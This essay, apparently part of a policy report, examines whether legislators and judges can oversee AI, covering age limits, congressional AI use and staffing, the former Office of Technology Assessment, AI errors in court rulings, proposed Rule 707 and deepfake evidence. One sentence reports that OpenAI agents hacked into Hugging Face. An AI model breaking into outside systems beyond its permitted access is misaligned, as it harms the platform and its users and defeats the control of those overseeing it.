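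Older overseers have also seen more things go wrong. A bank supervisor who is now 60 was 42 during the 2008 financial crisis, while a colleague who is now 30 was 12. Banks and rating agencies had relied on models that badly underestimated mortgage defaults. The older supervisor may not know how a language model works, but has watched firms trust models because other firms did, and might ask better questions about new ones.

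The value of experience is hard to measure. The OECD's *What does age have to do with skills proficiency* reports that older adults, despite lower test scores, do no worse than younger adults in the labour market and often do better. Experience that the tests don't measure could explain this, but so could seniority pay. Experience can also mislead when a new technology fails in an unfamiliar way. An image classifier, for example, may make very different mistakes from those a radiologist has learned over 30 years to expect from tired colleagues.

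Long service in an institution does not make someone an expert in everything it governs. The Congressional Research Service counted 10 engineers, 5 software company executives and 187 people with law degrees among the 541 members and delegates at the start of the current Congress. Replacing older lawyers with younger ones would add little technical expertise.

### Would younger overseers close the gap?

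Younger overseers would probably close some of the gap in AI literacy. They would do much less about the gap between people and machines, because AI outperforms young professionals too. The best models can now finish software tasks that would take even a young programmer about a week.

In the earlier example, an overseer who was right 90% of the time overruled the system at every disagreement, which turned its 10 errors into 100. A younger replacement who also did this but was right 95% of the time would leave 50 errors, still five times as many as the system makes alone. The replacement would do better to learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong, and an older overseer could learn this too.

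Youth could even be a disadvantage if it means inexperience, since beginners know less and are less able to question a confident answer. They may also learn less if they do their early work with AI.

Based on this evidence, I think age explains a good part of who has tried AI but rather little of who can check it, whatever the profession.

### Age limits and younger recruits

An age limit would be popular. Roll Call reported that in a July 2026 CNN poll, nearly 6 in 10 American adults called it a "major problem" that a quarter of Congress was over 70. Voters still tend to re-elect older incumbents, and the US Constitution sets minimum ages of 25 for the House and 30 for the Senate but no maximum.

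An age limit of 70 would still leave Congress middle-aged. The average member is now about 59. If the members over 70 average 76 and their replacements average 51, like recent newcomers, the average would fall to about 53. That is roughly the average age of American doctors, and few people would expect doctors to keep up with AI easily.

Without a limit, even high turnover changes the average age slowly. ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) describes a historic number of new members. Yet the new Senate will be less than a year younger on average than the last one was at its start, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). If the 19 departing senators were of average age, the 81 who remain would now average 65.9, two years more than in January 2025. Adding 19 newcomers with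 an average age of 55.1, the figure for the previous intake, would bring the Senate's average to 63.8, almost the same as in January 2025.

Newcomers also have little power relative to their numbers. Congress rewards seniority, so the members who chair committees and decide which AI bills get a hearing have usually served for a long time. Changing how committees choose their chairs might do more than lowering the average age, and would not need a constitutional amendment.

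Term limits are another way to bring in younger members. In single and lower chambers with term limits, 29.7% of members are 40 or younger, compared with 21.4% in all single and lower chambers, according to Joshi. Term limits may not be the whole cause, since countries that have them may differ in other ways, such as having younger populations. Young members are also less likely to stay. In a sample of 38 chambers, about half of the members aged 40 and under remained after the latest election, compared with three-quarters of members of all ages. If a parliament trains its young members in AI, many of them may leave before they have made much use of the training.

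Recruiting younger judges can backfire. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Favors Younger Judges in Shift From Previous Democrats* (2024) found that more than half of President Biden's appointees to the federal appeals courts were in their forties or younger when they joined. With life tenure, a judge appointed at 45 could still be hearing cases at 80, with a legal education more than half a century old.

Most comparable countries avoid this with a retirement age. The United States is the only Western democracy without age limits for its federal judges, Maryland Today reports, though Maryland's supreme court requires judges to retire by 70. Such rules are a blunt but workable way to deal with the risk of cognitive decline. In medicine, however, forcing doctors out at 65 would remove almost a quarter of the workforce, since 24.3% of active US physicians were 65 or older in 2025, according to AAMC's *2025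 Key Findings*.

An age limit meant to remedy ignorance of AI would pick out the wrong people too often. A limit of 70 would remove Representative Don Beyer, who is 76 and went back to university to study machine learning, but keep House Speaker Mike Johnson, who is 54 and said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI.

Francis Shen opposes a mandatory retirement age for federal judges and would prefer routine, private assessments of their cognitive functions, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Francis Shen* (2025). Assessing people directly makes more sense than going by their age, but a test of memory and reasoning would not show whether a judge can spot an AI system's mistakes. A more relevant test would give overseers real outputs from the system they supervise, some with planted errors, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct answers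 they reject. Hospitals and regulators could give it to staff of every age and repeat it whenever the system changes.

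## Can legislators oversee a technology many of them do not use?

Legislators oversee AI mainly by writing rules for the companies that build it, funding regulators and questioning executives at hearings. In September 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors, several of them in powerful posts, told Axios that they had never or rarely used AI.

### Who uses AI in Congress

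When Otterbein and colleagues asked Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, whether he used AI, he said, "Heavens no." James Risch, 83, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, doesn't use it either. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's technology legislation, didn't think he had ever used it. Rosa DeLauro, 83, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a "primer on AI". Maxine Waters, 88, couldn't remember whether she had tried it.

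Some politicians who use little or no AI are much younger than some who use it often. Andy Beshear, the 48-year-old governor of Kentucky, reads the AI summaries in Google's search results but otherwise avoids the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, apparently does not use it. Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, told Axios "I use it for everything!" and Representative Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day.

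The interviews were not a representative survey, and two dozen people are only about 4% of the country's 585 members of Congress and governors. The interviews therefore show that non-users hold important posts, but not how common they are. Five months earlier, NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* had reported that over a dozen Democratic senators, more than a quarter of the party's total, were experimenting with chatbots. Angus King, an 82-year-old independent, had asked Anthropic's Claude for figures on wind and solar capacity during a hearing with the energy secretary.

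Legislators who use AI also have very different experiences of it. Senator Mark Kelly has tried to build his own applications with Claude, while Senator Tim Kaine told Axios that the only AI he really knew was a tool that summarises email chains, often wrongly.

Senate rules limit which AI tools even a keen senator can try at work. In March 2026 the office of the Senate's chief information officer approved the chatbots Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and ChatGPT for use with Senate data. According to the memo, published in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, Copilot has access only to what a user puts into a prompt and does not search email or shared folders on its own. McDaniel (2026) reported in NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices may not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about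 AI safety. According to Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, these include agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a long series of steps without a person directing each one.

The limit makes sense for security, since an agent with access to a senator's email could leak it. But it means aides may be drafting rules for agents when they have used only chatbots, at least at work. The Senate could fix this cheaply with a few computers that have agents installed and no connection to Senate data.

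### Does a lawmaker have to use AI to regulate it?

One House Democrat told Axios that "anyone who's overseeing this has to be someone who's a regular user". Bernie Sanders, 84, who is among the AI industry's harshest critics in the Senate, similarly told NOTUS that you need a sense of the technology to know what you are talking about. Kaine disagrees. He has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgment more than the machine's. Pallone later sent Axios a blunter reply: "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated."

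Pallone's comparison to heroin does answer the claim that only users may regulate a technology. Members of Congress have long regulated aircraft and reactors that they could not operate themselves. But the comparison concerns whether to regulate, which is easier than deciding how. Heroin laws mostly forbid the drug, whereas most AI bills would let people keep using AI under certain conditions, so their drafters need to know how people ordinarily use it. Heroin also changes very little, so a senator could learn about it from a 20-year-old report, but a two-year-old report on AI would describe far weaker systems. Someone who judged AI by Kaine's email tool would badly underestimate it.

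Even legislators who use AI regularly may not learn to catch its mistakes, though. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. He said it was like talking to an expert, but that you don't know whether the answers are entirely correct. He can hardly check them while driving, so he gets little practice at catching mistakes.

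Ordinary use also reveals almost nothing about the dangers Congress is now debating. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a number of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Legislators could not have discovered this by chatting with ChatGPT. About a month earlier, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced a bill to make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. Such a law would inform members of Congress whether or not they use AI themselves.

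Overseeing AI can require technical knowledge that legislators would not gain by using it. *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a draft bill, circulated in Congress by lobbyists, that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Whether the bill would ever stop a dangerous model depends on whether tests before release can show that a risk is imminent. A senator who uses Claude every day is hardly better placed to judge that than Pallone is, but someone who has run such tests could explain the difficulty in ten minutes.

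The case for lawmakers using AI is a case for basic AI literacy, which they can acquire in a few afternoons. The best way is probably to question a current model about a subject they already know well. A senator with 30 years' experience of farm policy would notice mistakes about crop insurance that most people would miss. Both Hickenlooper and Pallone depend on advisers for the wording of a threshold.

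### The staff behind the members

Members of Congress usually get technical knowledge from briefings written by their committees' staff, which their own aides then interpret and adapt to their priorities. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found that no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI. Representative Moran planned to hire the first, for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He does not sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so he gets less help from their staff. Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*.

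Congress used to have many more committee staff. A 1946 law let each standing committee hire subject experts to help Congress oversee an executive branch that had grown enormously during the New Deal and the Second World War. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) shows that the number of House committee staff peaked at 2,233 in 1992 and was 1,947 in 1994. That autumn, the Republicans won the House after promising to cut committee staff by a third. By 1995 only 1,258 remained, 35% fewer than the year before, and in 2023 there were 1,170.

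The demands on Congress have grown. Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. She added that a 2024 Supreme Court decision that reduced courts' deference to federal agencies had moved responsibility for complex subjects from agency specialists to congressional offices. Congress therefore has to write more detailed laws with fewer specialists.

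Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, uses the House investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook to show what committee staff can do. Over 16 months, the antitrust subcommittee obtained nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people, including former employees and competitors. The questions at the July 2020 hearing were so specific that they caught the companies' chief executives off guard. An investigation like this produces information that a lawmaker could not get by using the companies' products or reading about them.

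The investigation also complicates the argument about staff numbers, because the House had fewer than 1,300 committee staff at the time. A small team can do excellent work if its committee gives it one job and more than a year to do it. However, the main bills that followed never became law.

Aides now fill some of the gap with chatbots. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use. The Washington Post found that aides use AI far more than their bosses. One House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A House policy of September 2024 requires a manager to approve work such as drafting a member's talking points with AI, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. But most of the aides who spoke to the Post said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could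 name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began in the middle of a garbled sentence, followed by a time and the words "Claude responded". An aide had pasted in the chatbot's reply unedited. The slip was harmless, but anyone who had read the first line would have caught it, and a plausible mistake about what the amendment did would have been much harder to notice.

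### The Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years Congress had its own office to advise it on technology. In the 1960s, federal research spending was rising, and the committees that oversaw it got their technical advice from the same executive agencies that would spend the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman from Ohio, complained that these agencies left Congress "outmanned and outgunned". He and Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, spent years building support for an alternative, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

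A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with a request from the head of a congressional committee. A board of 12 members of Congress, six from each chamber and split evenly between the parties, had to approve the work. OTA staff then carried out the study and wrote the report, with advice from a panel of outside experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. The report usually set out options and left the choice to Congress. The full report went to the committee that had asked for it, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

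The office produced about 750 reports, or roughly 33 a year, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Some were quick responses to a question, and others were long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. When the office closed in 1995, its annual budget was $22 million, about $45 million in today's dollars.

Newt Gingrich's new House majority wanted a smaller government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. Critics also said that the OTA duplicated the work of other bodies and was too slow. The complaint about speed was reasonable, since a full assessment commonly took a year and a half or more. At the recent pace, the length of task that AI can finish would grow about 32-fold in that time. Bias is a less convincing explanation for the closure, since Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who had sat on the OTA's board, called it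 "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress".

The closest replacement for the OTA is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. In its 2023 report *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, counted 49 people on the team in 2019 and 157 in August 2023. The OTA had about 140 permanent staff when it closed, so by 2023 the GAO team was at least as large.

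The team has not matched the OTA's output. Between 2019 and 2022 it published 46 assessments and short explainers, perhaps 12 to 15 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team was still growing then and also helps Congress oversee federal science programmes. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. It also has no equivalent of the OTA's board, on which twelve members of Congress from both parties shared responsibility for choosing the studies. That gave them a reason to read the results and defend the office, though they could not prevent its closure in 1995.

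### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany and the UK set up parliamentary technology offices around the time the OTA was at its height, and both still have them. The Bundestag has had its office since 1990. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee chooses what they study. Germany published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT launched. An assessment office can therefore work much faster than the OTA usually did, if members ask early and accept a preliminary answer.

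The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989. Its board includes members of both houses and outside scientists, and it is best known for short briefings, traditionally four pages long. PhD students on three-month placements write many of them. A four-page briefing can't settle how to word a legal threshold, but an MP can read it on the way to a debate, and it takes little work to update.

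At their present size, the German and British parliaments' advisory offices would not be enough for Congress. Ministries in Germany and the UK draft most of the important laws, so the parliament's advisers mainly help members question a text that civil servants have already worked through, whereas Congress writes its own laws. The British government has also put much of its AI expertise outside parliament, in the AI Security Institute, which can pay more than normal civil service rates.

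### Did advice change any laws?

The Brennan Center credits the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with helping to shape landmark legislation such as the Clean Air Act. During the debates of the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and ran models to show two committees what different provisions would do. This is good evidence that legislators wanted the advice and had it when they were making choices, but it doesn't show which clauses would have been different without it.

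The same report cites several statistical studies. In one, bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. In another, behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to pass as those that did not. These differences probably exaggerate the effect of advice. Sponsors with bigger staffs and more influence can do more research and are also better at passing bills. Some bills use research language because they fund research, and funding research is less controversial than regulating an industry. Even a bill that cites many studies and passes easily can be a bad law.

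An online consultation provides more direct evidence that outside knowledge can change a bill's wording. In 2019, the House Natural Resources Committee published a draft environmental justice bill and invited comments, many of them on technical matters such as the health risks of chemicals. About half of the comments made it into the final text, although the bill never became law.

Going without advice has also cost Congress money. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras along the border, which Boeing built but did not test adequately. Problems were visible by 2007, when Congress was apparently still relying on Boeing's testimony that the system used "proven technology". A competent adviser might have asked for the test results. Nobody can know whether Congress would have listened, but $1 billion would have funded the OTA for 45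 years at its final budget.

### Independent advice and industry advice

Much of the best knowledge about AI is inside the companies Congress is trying to regulate. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. That is slightly more than the last budget of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in today's money. Company briefings are free and easy to arrange, and a busy aide may have nothing to compare them with.

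Fellowships are meant to bring technical expertise into government. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Critics say these programs too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar regards privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. Fellows who leave after a year also take their knowledge with them, and during the fellowship they may be looking for a job at a company that would be subject to rules the office is drafting.

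Banning industry experts would be a mistake, because Congress would lose people who know how the systems work. The OTA took a better approach: it put industry experts on a panel with people who had other interests, and its own staff wrote the conclusions. A revived office could do the same and also screen panel members for conflicts of interest, as the Brennan Center recommends.

Chatbots are a newer way for the AI industry to advise Congress. When an aide asks ChatGPT to suggest questions for a hearing on AI, the suggestions come from a product made by one of the companies under scrutiny. They don't necessarily favour OpenAI, but an aide who doesn't know enough to write the questions would struggle to notice if an important one were missing.

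### What Congress could do now

Calls to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) multiplied in the autumn of 2026, including *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) and an article by the Federation of American Scientists. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so it could restart the office by funding it again. Zach Graves, who wrote a paper with Kosar on rebuilding the OTA, estimates that the office would cost close to $100 million a year today. He thinks a new office would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they used to.

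A revived office's main advantage would be its independence. Research cited by the Brennan Center found that congressional staff of both parties trust Congress's nonpartisan agencies. Even the most ideological staff trusted them twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. But a revived office would have to produce shorter work, and produce it faster, than the old one did, following the German or British model. The GAO team already has enough staff, so giving it a bipartisan board and a duty to answer urgent questions within weeks might achieve much of the same result for far less than $100 million.

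Hiring more committee staff would address a different weakness. An assessment office can explain why a threshold is unworkable, but committee staff negotiate the replacement wording and can help a committee obtain a company's internal documents. The House alone would need 777 more committee staff to return to its 1994 level. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $117 million a year, similar to the estimate for a new OTA, though only some of them would work on technology. The majority party hires most committee staff, so some of the expertise may leave whenever the House changes hands, as it is about to do.

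A permanent training office would be cheaper and could start sooner. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". The main obstacle seems to be time. A trainer interviewed by AEI said many congressional staff had fallen behind because their calendars were full, not because they were unwilling. Reaching them all is feasible. InnovateUS, a nonprofit that Noveck founded, enrolled more than 125,000 public servants in courses on AI and other subjects in a year, though that figure doesn't measure how much they learned.

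The content of the training matters too. The AEI trainer covers what a language model is and how to write a good prompt, with live demonstrations. That would help an aide use Copilot, but to judge the $1 billion threshold, the aide would need to learn how companies test models and what the tests miss. Senator Elissa Slotkin already requires her staff to take AI training and runs unannounced checks on how they use AI. A training office could help other senators do the same. Staff turnover is high, so the courses would have to run every year.

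Congress could also borrow expertise for a single hearing. Noveck describes a scheme in which more than 600 volunteer scientists supplied information and questions for over 40 congressional hearings. Such a scheme needs little money and no new agency. An aide preparing to question an AI company could get good questions from people who have tested its models. The scheme is less useful for drafting a law, which requires someone to work on the text for months.

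If Congress can afford only one of these measures, committee staff look like the best choice, because other advice is of little use until someone turns it into a subpoena or a clause in a bill. The two largest proposals together would cost a little over $200 million a year, a tiny share of a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The obstacle is mostly political. Kosar points out that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to ask for more. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker in January 2027, told colleagues in November that Congress would again act as a check on the executive branch, but Lenhart notes that his list of priorities included no plan to rebuild its staff.

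## Can judges tell when AI-made evidence or AI-written text is wrong?

A trial judge with a few clerks may have to rule on a question about AI the same afternoon it comes up, while a member of Congress can wait for committee staff to study it. Judges deal with AI in three roles. They or their staff use it in chambers (the judge's own office) for research and drafting. They police lawyers who file chatbot-written text. And they rule on evidence and disputes that involve AI, such as a facial recognition match or a video that one side calls fake.

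AI-written text is usually much easier to check than AI-made evidence. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, but there is no similar way to look up whether a recording is genuine.

### AI in chambers

The best figures on judges' own use of AI come from a random sample. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active US federal judges, taking the same proportion from the bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals courts. They emailed them a five-minute survey in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. Judges were more likely to use tools made for legal work, such as those built into the Westlaw database, than general chatbots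 such as ChatGPT.

Fewer than three in ten of the judges had taken AI training provided by their courts. Of all the judges surveyed, 45.5% said court administration had provided no AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. Three-quarters of those offered training took it. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers.

Allowing only for sampling error, the share of judges who use AI could be from about 53% to 70%. The 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger problem. If none of them used AI, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Only six replies came from appeals judges, and Jaitley and colleagues advise treating those as anecdotes. The survey also left out the older judges on senior status.

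Above all, the survey measured use and training, not competence.

### Two withdrawn rulings

In a June 2025 opinion in a securities lawsuit, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey misstated the outcomes of several earlier cases and included quotations that do not appear in them, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law with an order that misquoted the law and named people who had no part in the case. Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. One of the lawyers told Neals that litigants elsewhere had already cited his opinion as precedent.

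In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them, both judges admitted that staff had drafted the rulings with generative AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*). A law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out without the usual review (Reuters, 2025), so the two cases are weak evidence about whether judges can recognise AI errors.

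Both judges then changed their procedures, as summarised in Particle News' *Federal Judges Say Staff Used ChatGPT, Perplexity in Withdrawn, Error-Filled Orders*. Neals put in writing a ban on generative AI for research and drafting that he had previously given his staff only orally, and he added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft independently, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

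The printouts seem more dependable than a ban. Neals's intern had already ignored one ban, and a judge can't easily tell whether someone has used a chatbot, but a missing printout is obvious. A reviewer could use the printouts to catch an invented case or quotation without understanding AI, but would catch a subtle misreading of a real case only by reading the case properly.

The federal courts' administrative office issued its first interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both rulings. The guidance allows cautious use and holds judges accountable for all work they do with AI. The courts declined to share the text with Bloomberg Government for its article *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. In that article, a judge named Goddard, who uses AI for some first drafts, warned that students now arrive in chambers having learned to write with AI and may assume that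 this is fine. Younger staff can therefore add to the risk, whatever the judge's age.

### Policing lawyers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of lawyers filing AI errors, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts around the world have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file, so judges could punish them without a new law.

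Judges don't always notice fake citations. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. The state's court of appeals threw out the order in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. American judges commonly sign orders that the winning side has drafted, so a chatbot's mistake can become a ruling even if no one in chambers uses AI.

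Some judges have issued standing orders that require lawyers to disclose when they have used AI. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) describes an event held by Everlaw, a legal software company, where three judges discussed the shortcomings of such rules. A disclosure doesn't show whether the citations are real. As AI becomes part of ordinary research software, almost every filing might include a disclosure, and judges would learn nothing from it. A signed statement that someone has looked up every case would be more useful.

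### How judges screen expert evidence

Judges can't check AI output by looking up citations when the output is itself the evidence. In those cases, US federal judges rely on rules written for human experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. Before that, many courts asked only whether the method was generally accepted in its field.

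The Court suggested several questions for judges to consider:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? This is the idea of falsifiability, that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong.
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do any standards control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

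Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Many states follow *Daubert* or a similar standard, though some still focus mainly on whether the expert's methods are generally accepted in their field.

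A low error rate can mislead a judge. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and the police compare a photo of a robber with a database of a million people. They should expect about 100 false matches. A judge who hears only that the error rate is 0.01% might conclude that any match is almost certainly right, when at most one of about 101 matches could be the robber. The judge also needs to ask whether the error rate came from tests on blurry photos like the one in the case and on people like the defendant.

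In a partial dissent in *Daubert*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he did not know what falsifiability meant as a test of whether a theory is scientific, and he suspected that some other federal judges wouldn't either.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues tested how well judges understand the *Daubert* guidelines for admitting scientific evidence in a survey of 400 state trial judges, published in 2001 as *Asking the Gatekeepers*. They asked the judges how they would apply each guideline and graded the answers. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% clearly understood error rate, compared with 71% for peer review and 82% for general acceptance. The judges did much better on the guidelines that let them defer to scientists than on those that required them to assess the science themselves. About nine in ten nonetheless supported the role of judges as gatekeepers for scientific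 evidence.

The survey is 25 years old, and most of those judges have probably retired. Some may have understood error rates better than they could explain them to an interviewer. But an experiment from the same period supports the survey's findings. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges descriptions of a study that an expert wanted to present. Some versions had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, but the flaws made no real difference to whether the judges would admit the study. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI evidence, although it would be fairly cheap.

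### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. For example, a technician might run a facial recognition system and present the match in court without knowing how the system works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin as saying that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

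The committee that drafts federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which would hold "machine-generated" evidence to the same tests as a human expert's testimony. It published a draft in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Critics called the rule premature or its wording too broad, and some feared it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

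The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but took no further action on it (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version covers only artificial intelligence and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

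The revised rule would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would take effect in more than three years at the earliest, at least seven years after ChatGPT's release. Even that now looks optimistic, because in November Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

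The draft commentary to Rule 707 advises judges to exclude most output from a system that nobody can explain, but the side offering the evidence could overcome this with studies showing a low error rate. This exception seems sensible, since many useful systems are hard to explain. But it would be hard for judges to apply because it depends on error rates, the concept that judges in the 2001 survey understood least.

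Bellin would fill the gap with hearsay law, which generally excludes statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove what they assert. The committee doubts that hearsay law applies to AI output. The law exists because a party can't cross-examine an absent speaker, and the committee thinks no one can cross-examine an AI system at all. If Bellin's approach excluded AI output by default, judges would need less scientific knowledge, but they might also exclude reliable evidence.

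### Fakes that nobody can see

Rule 707 addresses evidence that everyone knows AI produced, whereas deepfakes are convincing AI-made fabrications that one side presents as genuine. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel of specialists that spoke to the committee on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. If they are right, training will not teach judges to spot a good fake by looking at it.

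Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey in early 2026 had seen a litigant challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. That count leaves out any fakes that nobody questioned. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes a Texas case mentioned in one survey answer, in which a confidential informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without saying why. The deception became public when the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, came up for sentencing. Brinsa notes that it is still unclear whether AI was involved.

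Under current rules, a party can usually get a video before the jury by calling a witness who recognises the people in it. A deepfake could pass this test, because it may fool the witness too. The committee has drafted a stricter rule, 901(c), and is keeping it in reserve. A party that calls an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was one. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

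Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could meet the first requirement if the fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, has since listed eight kinds of evidence that might meet it, including odd timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent facts that contradict it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself.

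A judge can assess a suspect video without training in spotting fakes by asking who recorded it, on what device and where the original is. Judges have long asked similar questions about disputed letters and wills, so an experienced judge who knows little about AI may do this quite well. Cases where this information is missing will remain difficult for everyone.

Knowing that AI made something does not always protect a judge from its influence. At a sentencing in Arizona in 2025, the family of a man killed in a road-rage shooting played an AI video in which his likeness forgave the killer in words his sister had written. The judge praised the video, said the forgiveness felt genuine, and imposed a sentence a year longer than prosecutors had requested. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that an Arizona court has since overturned a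 sentence in a case involving an AI-generated video of a victim.

### Ontario

Since late 2024, Ontario has required lawyers who file a written argument in court to certify that every authority cited in it is authentic. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), Justice Fred Myers needed only a web browser to find that some links in a lawyer's written argument led to unrelated cases or to nothing. The certificate evidently doesn't stop every invented case, but it makes clear who is responsible.

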